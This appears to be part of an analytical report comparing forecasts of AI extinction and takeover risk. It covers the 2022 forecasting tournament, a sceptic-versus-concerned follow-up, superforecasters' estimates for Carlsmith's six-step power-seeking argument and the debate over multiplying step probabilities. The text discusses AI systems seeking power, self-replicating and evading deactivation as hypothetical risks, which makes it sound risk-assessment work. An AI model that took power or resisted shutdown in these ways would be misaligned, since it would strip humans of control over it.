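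Fear of extinction could have jumped while these broader attitudes stayed the same. Some of that fear certainly predated September's news, because YouGov had recorded rising concern in 2025 and more than a quarter of voters in The Argument's poll already called extinction likely in early June. Measuring the effect of the news would require asking the same question about extinction just before the warnings and again a few months later, when the immediate alarm had passed.

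## Superforecasters against experts in the 2022 tournament and its follow-up

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate change or existential risk in general. They worked on human extinction and other threats to humanity for about four months, whereas a respondent in an opinion poll may spend a few seconds on extinction. By the end, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%.

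### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October in four stages. Participants made their own forecasts and wrote down their reasons, then revised both as they worked in teams. Each team also summarised the arguments its members had made. The organisers asked everyone to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59 questions. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, later complained that this spread the debate over too many questions, and that the discussion achieved little after the first couple of weeks.

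Paying people for correct forecasts of extinction wouldn't work. Nobody who predicted it correctly could collect the prize, so anyone interested only in the money would answer 0%. According to Astral Codex Ten, most of the prize money therefore went to participants who made persuasive arguments, correctly guessed what others would answer, or correctly predicted smaller events that might come before a disaster, such as a limited nuclear exchange.

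### Reciprocal scoring

For questions with a deadline after 2030, the institute scored people on their guesses about one another. This method is called reciprocal scoring, and it works as follows:

1. Each participant gives their own probability, for example of extinction from AI by 2100.
2. They also predict what the superforecasters and the experts will answer.
3. Once forecasting closes, the organisers compare these predictions with the answers the two groups actually gave.
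4. The closer the predictions, the higher the score.

Suppose Ann puts the risk at 20% and predicts that the median estimate will be 2% among superforecasters and 10% among experts. Ben puts the risk at 0.5% and predicts medians of 0.5% and 4%. The actual medians were 0.38% and 3%, so Ben gets the better score. Ann's own 20% estimate doesn't affect her score, so she isn't penalized for giving her honest opinion or rewarded if she is right.

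Karger and colleagues argued for this method in March 2022, a few months before the tournament. They said that skill at predicting other forecasters' judgments can be measured now, even on topics where accuracy can't. Predicting those judgments well requires working out which evidence other informed people will find convincing. The institute says there is evidence that people who are good at this are also more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this holds for forecasts that run to 2100.

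The method's obvious weakness is that it rewards knowledge of the crowd. If the whole crowd is wrong, whoever best predicts its mistake wins, and a participant who noticed something everyone else missed gets no credit. The method may also favour people who know one another. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. They outscored the experts in the tournament because they were better at predicting superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts.

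This affects how to read the tournament's finding that people with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of the danger. The top-scoring fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. The top-scoring fifth of AI experts gave a 3% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI, compared with 12% for all AI experts.

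The low estimates of those who scored best at predicting other people's forecasts are weak evidence that the risk from AI is low. People with better judgment may see less danger, but people also tend to assume that others think as they do. In the journal paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues report that those most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. Superforecasters were nearly half of the participants and gave low estimates, so someone whose own estimate was low could have predicted theirs well just by assuming that they agreed.

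### What the groups predicted

The median estimates for 2100 were:

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: more than 10% of people die within five years | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction: fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

Superforecasters put the chance that nuclear weapons would cause a catastrophe at 4%, almost twice their estimate for AI. But they thought AI was roughly ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the median estimates for extinction from any cause were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts in all fields.

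An AI takeover that left more than 5,000 people alive did not count as extinction, so many of the participants' arguments were about whether AI would kill the last few thousand. Teams pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand belong to tribes without contact with the outside world. They argued that hunting these people down would take an AI system a lot of resources and bring it little benefit. One team compared them to raccoons, which it said nobody would expect an AI system to exterminate because they pose no threat to it.

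These are good reasons to doubt that AI would kill everyone, but they have little bearing on whether it could take control. Suppose a forecaster gives a takeover by 2100 a 30% chance and thinks one takeover in a hundred would leave fewer than 5,000 survivors. Her answer to the extinction question would be 0.3%, slightly below the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. It would be a serious mistake to read that median as their estimate of all the ways AI could overthrow humanity.

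Both groups also gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 and, separately, the time of 100 new researchers among threats to humanity. When it asked how to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these threats, superforecasters ended up putting nuclear weapons first and AI second. They may have thought that work on AI risk was underfunded compared with work on better-known dangers, even though they considered AI unlikely to kill everyone.

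### Why discussion changed so little

The organisers expected months of argument to bring the groups closer together, but Karger and colleagues report that neither side materially changed the other's views. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, and less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, which is easier to get away with when the answer won't be known for decades. In support of the second explanation, they note that people who were strongly worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

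Careful reasoning could also produce that pattern. Someone who thinks the danger will come from AI far more capable than today's should expect little harm in the next few years and much more after that. Their forecasts would look the same if they were only protecting an opinion.

Poor discussion may also have been part of the problem. One participant recalled that only about a third of his group took part, and others remembered careless answers, including a higher probability for an event by 2030 than for the same event by 2050. Astral Codex Ten suggested that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about extinction from AI and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while answering a dozen other questions. McCluskey didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though the institute says its experts included well-published AI researchers from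 leading laboratories.

### Three explanations for the gap

Recruitment may help explain the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them consider AI a leading threat to humanity, so the organisers may have recruited a more pessimistic group than they would have found among AI specialists at large.

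Still, the median answer in AI Impacts' 2023 survey was 5%, though to a broader question, which suggests that people can arrive at estimates of a few per cent without having spent time among effective altruists. Recruitment probably explains only part of the gap between the tournament's two groups.

The briefing material, which listed earlier estimates of the risk from AI, may also have influenced the forecasts. One reader of the results counted seven such estimates: 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. He suspected anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. He thought the experts had been afraid to stray far from 5%, while superforecasters were better at resisting this tendency.

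Both groups saw the same list, so anchoring can explain the gap only if it affected them differently. It could also have lowered some answers. A participant who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22% suspected that others had taken 10% as the most alarmed position anyone could hold and that they didn't want to look crazier. To measure the effect, the institute would have had to hide the list from a random half of the participants.

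People who expect powerful AI to arrive late or never should also estimate a low risk for this century. McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement came from different views of how powerful AI would become by 2100. He thought many superforecasters saw the latest progress as more of the hype that had led to disappointment before.

A survey after the tournament allows a rough test of this explanation. The institute asked participants to assume that by 2070 artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived and the world economy had grown by more than 15% in a single year. AGI here meant cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour or transform society as profoundly. If timing fully explained the gap between the groups, these assumptions should have brought their estimates together.

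| Median risk of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2100, if growth exceeds 15% by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| By 2200, if growth exceeds 15% by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

(The top row differs from the main results because not everyone answered the survey. Only 21 to 23 AI experts did.)

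Even when both groups assumed AGI, the experts' median estimate for 2100 was six times the superforecasters', so different expectations about when or whether AGI will arrive explain only a modest part of the gap. Extending the forecast by a century made more difference. Many superforecasters seem to have thought that AI could wipe out humanity but would need longer to do it.

The follow-up question did not name AI as the cause of "human extinction", which is a reason for caution about the results. In the AGI scenario, the groups' answers for 2100 were 1% and 6%, the same as their estimates for extinction from any cause in the main tournament. If they took the question literally, the assumption of AGI may have changed their estimates very little.

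Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, so accuracy on those questions also doesn't show which group to believe.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a follow-up with fewer people, one main question and much closer supervision. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how it recruited 22 participants who strongly disagreed about the risk. The eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists with a good knowledge of AI, whom the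 organisers expected to put it above 10%. The organisers began their search for the concerned group with suggestions from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The term usually also includes permanent disempowerment, but under this definition an AI takeover that left a large, prosperous population would not count. One concerned participant lowered their forecast during the project partly because they had come to see a takeover outside the definition as more likely.

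The participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing on a private forum and making forecasts. Every two weeks, each had a video call, usually moderated, with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's views. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
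|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

By the end, the most worried sceptic's estimate was close to that of the least worried person on the other side. The sceptics' highest estimate was 20,000 times their lowest.

The concerned group's median fell by five percentage points, but little of this was due to the sceptics. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

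The choice of participants made agreement less likely. The sceptics had already spent months debating the question in the 2022 tournament without their estimates going above 1%. Undecided people might have reacted quite differently.

People don't often change their minds in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of researchers who had worked with an academic opponent described a change in beliefs on either side, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated. Those researchers could also learn from the results of studies they had run together, while the institute's participants mostly had only each other's arguments.

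### Two ways to count the steps

In a survey at the end, each group could list most of the other's best arguments, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason they kept disagreeing. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought it very hard to kill everyone and distrusted theories without real-life examples. The sceptics knew that the concerned participants were worried about fast progress and the difficulty of giving AI systems the right goals.

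However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's case left out the argument the group had listed first, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics made the opposite argument in their own case, that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out.

Invented numbers show how much depends on the starting point. A sceptic might say that extinction requires five steps: AI becomes far more capable than humans, it develops dangerous goals, nobody notices in time, it acquires the means to kill everyone, and it uses them. If she gives each step a 25% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the total is

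0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Someone in the concerned group might say that survival requires three things: researchers learn to control advanced AI, every important company uses their methods, and governments stop anyone who doesn't. If he gives each of them a 91% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, then

0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91 = 0.75,

which leaves a 25% risk. Neither person has chosen an extreme number for any step, yet they end up close to the two groups' starting medians.

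They can't both be right, and multiplying more carefully won't settle which of them is. The sceptic has to show that the disaster needs all five steps, and that the remaining steps wouldn't be easy for a highly capable AI system with dangerous goals. The concerned participant has to show that humanity would die out if any one of his three safeguards failed. Some failures might kill many people without causing extinction, or do no lasting harm.

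The groups also disagreed about which claim needed unusually strong evidence. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years would be gone within a lifetime. The concerned participants wanted such evidence for the claim that humans could keep living safely alongside something more intelligent, since the arrival of humans had wiped out so many large animals.

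Some readers of the institute's summary saw the sceptics' continued doubt as evidence against the case for AI risk. One wrote that if a long theoretical argument can't persuade people with excellent forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough to overcome the poor record of such arguments about the future. That is a reasonable point, but the forecasters' records are for short-range questions, and the organisers chose these forecasters partly because they were unconvinced.

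### What would change their minds

The organisers also wanted to find "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. The participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 of these, and about an hour on each of four questions. For every crux, they estimated how likely the event was and how high the risk would be if it happened.

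A good crux must be uncertain and informative. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. The two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average to her current 20%, as they must if she is consistent.

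The crux that did most to bring the sides together was very like Alice's. It asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation in the wild. The median pair of opponents on this question, under the aliases Blake and Yael, gave these answers:

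| | Risk now | Chance that testers find these abilities | Risk if they do | Risk if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake, sceptic | 0.20% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael, concerned | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | | 30.3 | 19.2 |

If testers do find these abilities, the gap between Blake and Yael will widen from nearly 23 points to 30.3. If they don't, Yael will worry less and the gap will narrow to 19.2. The question brings the two closer on average only because both think a negative result is more likely. Rosenberg and colleagues combine their forecasts into a 22% chance of a positive result, which makes the expected gap 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points. The best crux the project found would therefore narrow the gap by only about one point.

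A sceptic's low estimate limits how much she can expect to change her mind. If she puts the risk at 0.1%, she can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that she will later raise it to 1%, because a 10% chance of holding a 1% estimate already accounts for the full 0.1%. She could still be persuaded. The median sceptic would have raised her estimate from 0.1% to 1% if testers had found the abilities in the METR question, but thought there was only a 1% chance of that.

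Each side also gave the most weight to the opinions of people like itself. The sceptics' most informative question was whether, by 2030, the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. Among questions due to resolve by then, the concerned group's most informative was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would say they had halved their estimates. If they did, the concerned group's median forecast would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Participants probably took a change of opinion among people they trusted as a sign of new evidence.

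Some topics that often come up in debates about AI mattered little. Average US economic growth of 4% a year until 2030 would not have changed the median estimate in either group. Global growth of more than 15% in a single year by 2070 would have changed many people's estimates, but in opposite directions. Ten participants would have become more worried, because such growth would show how powerful AI had become, and eight would have become less worried, because it might show that people could control AI.

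These conditional forecasts are shaky. For one question, participants considered what risk of existential catastrophe they would estimate if AI had killed people in two separate incidents by 2030, the later one deadlier. The concerned group's median was 37% after ten minutes' thought but 17% after about an hour, which was below its starting estimate. Several concerned participants also lowered their forecasts that spring because governments were paying attention to AI, although the group had mostly not expected new policies to affect its estimates much.

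### The next thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers then asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. These included human extinction, the world's population falling by at least half, and average human well-being dropping below 4 out of 10. The concerned group's median implied a 40% chance that AI would cause at least one of these harms by 3023, and the sceptics' implied 30%.

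Karger presented this to Rodriguez and Harris as a sign that the groups disagreed mainly about timing. But the question differed from the original one in two ways, since it covered both more outcomes and more time. The project's figures for 2100 make it possible to separate them:

| Median estimate | Concerned | Sceptics | Concerned divided by sceptics | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
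| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 19.9 |
| Any harm on the list by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27.4 |
| Any harm on the list by 3023 | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

Lengthening the list of outcomes removes most of the disagreement when it is measured as a ratio, even before the extra nine centuries are added. In percentage points, the longer list widens the gap and the extra time closes it. The near-agreement therefore depends on both changes, not just the longer timeframe.

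The sceptics put the chance of one of the harms at 12% between 2100 and 2200 and 20% between 2200 and 3000, compared with 3% and 1% for the concerned group. The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to almost 40%, although their median chance of avoiding every harm was 70%, which implies a 30% chance of at least one. Medians for separate questions don't have to add up, but the mismatch shows that the 30% is only a rough estimate.

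The groups also had different disasters in mind. The concerned group's median estimates for extinction before 2100 caused by people misusing AI, by AI deliberately, and by AI accidentally add up to 15.5%, over two-fifths of its 35%. The sceptics' add up to 0.06%, less than a hundredth of their 7.6%. Among these harms, the sceptics seem to have worried most that people would misuse AI and make life much worse. They gave this a 4% chance, twice the concerned group's figure. The result therefore doesn't support a claim that sceptical forecasters see a 30% chance of human extinction.

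It does show that many of the sceptics weren't complacent. One said "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another argued that governments should respond to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity just as they would to a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

Both groups expected AI to become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics expected a long delay after that, because some important tasks might still need people, robots might lag behind software, and society might decide against using the most powerful systems widely. They gave that last possibility a 20% chance, while the concerned group gave it 4%.

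The difference in expected timing was clearest when the two groups were asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, though three of the eleven sceptics answered "never". Such a change could happen without anyone dying, and some participants didn't think it would necessarily be bad.

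## Superforecasters' estimates of the steps to an AI takeover

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38%, but that figure excludes any AI takeover with more than a few thousand survivors. In a separate exercise between September 2022 and May 2023, superforecasters estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity, regardless of how many people survived. They estimated the probability of each step towards a takeover, using the steps in a report by Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Multiplying their median answers gives about a 0.5% chance of a takeover by 2070, compared with just over 5% from Carlsmith's original figures.

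### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand the world well enough to see how power over people would help those plans succeed. Carlsmith worries that developers will accidentally give such systems the wrong goals. Because power is useful for almost any goal, the systems might try to take it and resist anyone who tried to stop them.

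He breaks this worry into six steps, all with a deadline of 2070. Each percentage assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
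| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The full calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. The takeover is complete at step 5. Step 6 is mostly a value judgment about whether the future would be much worse as a result, and someone who expected the AI systems to rule well could reasonably doubt that it would be.

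Carlsmith's lowest figures are for steps 3 and 5. On step 3, he expected it to be very hard to make a system that would never seek power, but developers only need to prevent power-seeking in the situations that actually arise, and testing should expose many problems first. On step 5, a trillion dollars of damage is roughly equal to six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less than losing control of the world. He thought people might well respond effectively after a disaster of that size.

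He was unsure of these numbers. The total ranged from about 1% to 40% when he used low and high estimates for every step, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also noted that most people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

### The people who checked his numbers

Open Philanthropy asked a group that included philosophers, AI safety researchers and an academic computer scientist to review the report. Carlsmith published their overall estimates in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. They range from about 1 in 5 million (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares of MIRI).

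Reviewers read the report and then gave a probability for each step and for the whole chain. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked only for rough figures. It explained that if you would rather bet $10,000 on a ten-sided die coming up 1 than on an event happening, you think the event is less than 10% likely. Just before the question about the whole chain, the form repeated Carlsmith's probabilities for the six steps and his overall estimate of 5%, which may have pulled some answers towards his.

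Open Philanthropy also recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a company that supplies forecasts by superforecasters. Twenty-one of them, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, filled in a very similar form on their own in September 2022. They then moved to a shared platform where they could challenge one another, and other superforecasters joined in. Carlsmith, in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023), reports the medians of everyone's last forecasts after a final round in May 2023. Here they are beside the earlier answers:

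| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Reviewers, median | Superforecasters alone, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 57.5% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 50% | 13.5% | 5% |
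| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 76.5% | 40% |
| The six figures multiplied | 5.1% | 8.3% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate given | 5% | 2% | 0.3% | 1% |

(The reviewers' column covers eleven people, a few of whom skipped a question. It leaves out Soares, who answered a shorter version.)

### Where the superforecasters part company with Carlsmith

By May 2023 the superforecasters gave the first three steps a combined chance of 42%, twice Carlsmith's figure. But they gave the last three a combined chance of only 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%.

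Step 5 accounts for the largest difference between the superforecasters and Carlsmith. Carlsmith thought that if AI systems seeking power had already done a trillion dollars of damage, there was a 40% chance they would go on to take over. The superforecasters said 5%, which alone makes their total eight times lower. Steps 4 and 6 each lower it by a further factor of about two and a half. The reviewers' medians for all three steps are much closer to Carlsmith's, though individual reviewers' estimates for step 5 ranged from well under 1% to 95%.

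The superforecasters' low total doesn't come from doubting that powerful AI would be built. If the first two steps were certain, their total would rise only from 0.2% to 0.3%, while Carlsmith's would rise from 5.1% to 9.9%. Step 2 in particular looks far more likely in 2026, with companies competing to sell AI agents, than it did in 2021. But a reader can accept that progress has been faster than Carlsmith expected and still get a tiny total by using the superforecasters' estimates of what happens after things go wrong.

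Step 6 affects how to read their answers as estimates of a takeover, because the median superforecaster thought a permanent loss of human power would probably not be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith sees this as largely an ethical question, on which he sees less reason to defer to forecasters. The answers could also depend on what people pictured. One reviewer, Ben Garfinkel, asked whether humanity would count as disempowered under a benign AI dictator that left people about as free as they are today. Carlsmith was inclined to say that it wouldn't if humans could still direct plenty of resources as they liked. A superforecaster who had that sort of world in mind would naturally give step 6 a low probability.

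Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only somewhat in response. The written arguments hadn't changed his mind much, and he wasn't sure how far to trust superforecasters on questions with such distant deadlines. But high estimates from them would have made him more confident in his view, so he accepted that ignoring low ones would be inconsistent.

### Two answers from the same people

In May 2023, the superforecasters' overall estimate of the chance of a catastrophe was 1%, five times the 0.2% that comes from multiplying their medians for the six steps. The gap is larger in percentage points for a takeover. Multiplying the first five medians gives a 0.5% chance of a takeover, but if the overall 1% is right and only 40% of takeovers would be catastrophes, the chance is 2.5%.

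The steps did not necessarily lead the superforecasters to underestimate the risk. Even if everyone is consistent, multiplying the median estimates for each step may not give the median estimate for the whole chain. For example, three people might judge two steps. The first says 90% and 10%, the second 10% and 90%, and the third 50% for both. The median for each step is 50%, which gives 25% when multiplied, but two of the three people put the whole chain at 9%, so that is the median.

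The other columns of the table show the same effect. The reviewers' medians multiply to 8.3%, four times their median overall estimate, and the medians of the superforecasters' first answers multiply to three times theirs. In May 2023 the mismatch ran in the opposite direction, so medians alone can't show that splitting the question lowered anyone's answer.

In September 2022, 18 superforecasters gave a single figure for the whole chain as well as answers for its six steps. For at least 12 of them, the single figure was almost exactly the product of their six answers. They had apparently calculated it by multiplying, so for most of the group the overall estimate was not an independent check on the six answers.

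Two of the other forecasters gave overall risks far higher than the product of their estimates for each step. One put the overall risk at 15%, but that person's steps multiply to 0.4%. The other put it at 5%, with steps that multiply to 0.007%. They may have misread the form, which asked for the chance of each step *once the earlier ones had happened*. The first person's answers for the last three steps were 40%, 15% and 10%, which would make sense as the chance that a step and all the earlier ones happen. The second person's were 7%, 5% and 6%, which nearly fit that reading, although such a chance can't rise from 5% to 6%. If they did misread the form, multiplying their answers counts their doubts about the early steps repeatedly.

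In a two-part question, the superforecasters also gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, and a 6% chance that, if it came by then, humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential by 2200 because it had lost control of AGI. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, more than double their 1% for the six-step chain. Having fewer steps is one possible reason for the difference, but the two-part question also allowed another 130 years for the disaster and didn't require the same route to it.

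### What splitting a question does to the answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, thinks multiplying the probabilities of many steps is a bad way to estimate anything. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he uses the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. Once Trump had passed the first four, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance, but his chance on prediction markets was 74%.

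Part of the trouble is that when people estimate the chance of a later step, they don't fully imagine the earlier ones having happened. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless with AI, and a disaster requires three steps, each with a 20% chance in a careful world and an 80% chance in a careless one. Without knowing which world this is, you would give each step a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But if the first step happens, the world is probably careless, and the chance of the second rises to 68%. If that happens too, the chance of the third is 76%. The chance of disaster is therefore 0.50 × 0.68 × 0.76, or about 26%.

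In Carlsmith's chain, a trillion dollars of damage would suggest that companies had ignored warnings or that governments couldn't cooperate, and either would make a takeover more likely. A forecaster who pictures today's world with a large accident added to it will give step 5 too low a probability.

Yudkowsky also objects that a chain of steps leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith agrees, and calls his result a lower bound for catastrophes caused by AI seeking power. For example, someone might accidentally release a dangerous system that didn't look attractive to use. He added a percentage point or two for such cases. In his replies to Garfinkel, he mentions another route, in which AI systems build their own economy and outgrow human institutions without doing any "damage". Step 4 wouldn't happen, but people might still end up with very little power.

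People also avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so a long enough list of steps can make almost anything look unlikely. Small changes to each step then add up. Here are the totals if every step rises by ten percentage points, or to 100% where there isn't room for ten:

| | Original steps | Original total | Raised steps | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65, 80, 40, 65, 40, 95 | 5.1% | 75, 90, 50, 75, 50, 100 | 12.7% |
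| Superforecasters, May 2023 | 80, 90, 58, 25, 5, 40 | 0.2% | 90, 100, 68, 35, 15, 50 | 1.6% |

Few people could justify choosing 65% over 75% for any of these steps, but raising every step by ten points takes Carlsmith's total from 5% to above the 10% he later settled on. The same change raises the superforecasters' total nearly eightfold, largely because their estimate for step 5 triples from 5% to 15%. Lowering each of Carlsmith's steps by ten points reduces his total to 1.6%.

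None of this makes a single overall guess more reliable. A person who says "20%" has still made assumptions about whether companies will build these systems and whether anyone could stop them, but nobody else can see those assumptions. Carlsmith argues that forecasting the conclusion directly can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that some outcomes do require many conditions. Van Gelder (2016) notes in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* that people are also said to make the opposite mistake to the one Yudkowsky describes, by failing to multiply the probabilities in a chain of independent events.

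Jeff Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), after Yudkowsky had cited his estimate of the odds of being revived after cryonic freezing as an especially bad example of it. Kaufman conceded that it is very hard to imagine several surprising things having already happened. But he says businesses routinely predict how many people will buy something by estimating how many will get through each stage of a sale, and that this works much better than guessing the final figure. Forecasters of an AI takeover can't check their estimates for each stage against past cases, as businesses can with past customers. Still, Silver's miss isn't strong evidence against the method, since people seldom write about the long shots that lost.

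Splitting a forecast into steps can also raise the estimate. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, imagines asking whether humanity will survive superintelligent AI in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. Even a seemingly generous 99% chance of survival each year gives only a 37% chance of surviving all hundred, which leaves a 63% chance that everyone dies. Harms was warning a blogger who had reached an estimate of 2.6% by multiplying the probabilities of five stages. The blogger had anticipated the objection in his original post, where he wrote that each probability assumed the earlier stages had happened, and that a story with several doubtful steps deserves some scepticism.

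Carlsmith tried to check for the effect by cutting his argument to three steps. He gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%, though he admitted that he was too used to the six-step version for this to be much of a test. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares put the same three steps at 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% in total, and thought even that was probably too low, partly because he had split the question up. Both men used the same steps, so the number of steps can't explain the gap between their totals. It also can't explain by itself why the superforecasters' six figures multiply to so much less than Carlsmith's. The superforecasters and Carlsmith disagreed about what would happen once AI systems started trying to take power.

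## Experts, superforecasters and the public on one panel, 2025 and 2026

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions in roughly monthly rounds, which avoids the usual need to allow for different wordings and dates when comparing groups. It calls the project the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and each round a wave. In Wave 9, in May and June 2026, superforecasters gave the highest probability of an AI disaster and the public the lowest, though a disaster could mean as few as 50 deaths.

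### How the institute chose the panel

The first three waves drew 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The institute wanted experts whom policymakers might consult, so it looked for computer scientists with many citations or top-rated conference papers, economists who study technology, people who had helped build leading AI models, and researchers at think tanks. It also invited people from TIME magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, 12 of whom took part, and let invitees recommend others. The experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, a wider mix than in the AI Impacts surveys, which covered only published AI researchers.

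Of the roughly 4,000 experts on the institute's main lists, 280 (7%) completed at least one survey. AI Impacts had a 15% response rate, but it asked people to complete only one 16-minute survey. The typical LEAP expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and was paid $2,000 a year.

Some groups of experts were much more likely than others to accept the invitation. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who took part. The institute defined such ties broadly and included anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Employees of the top AI labs made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who took part.

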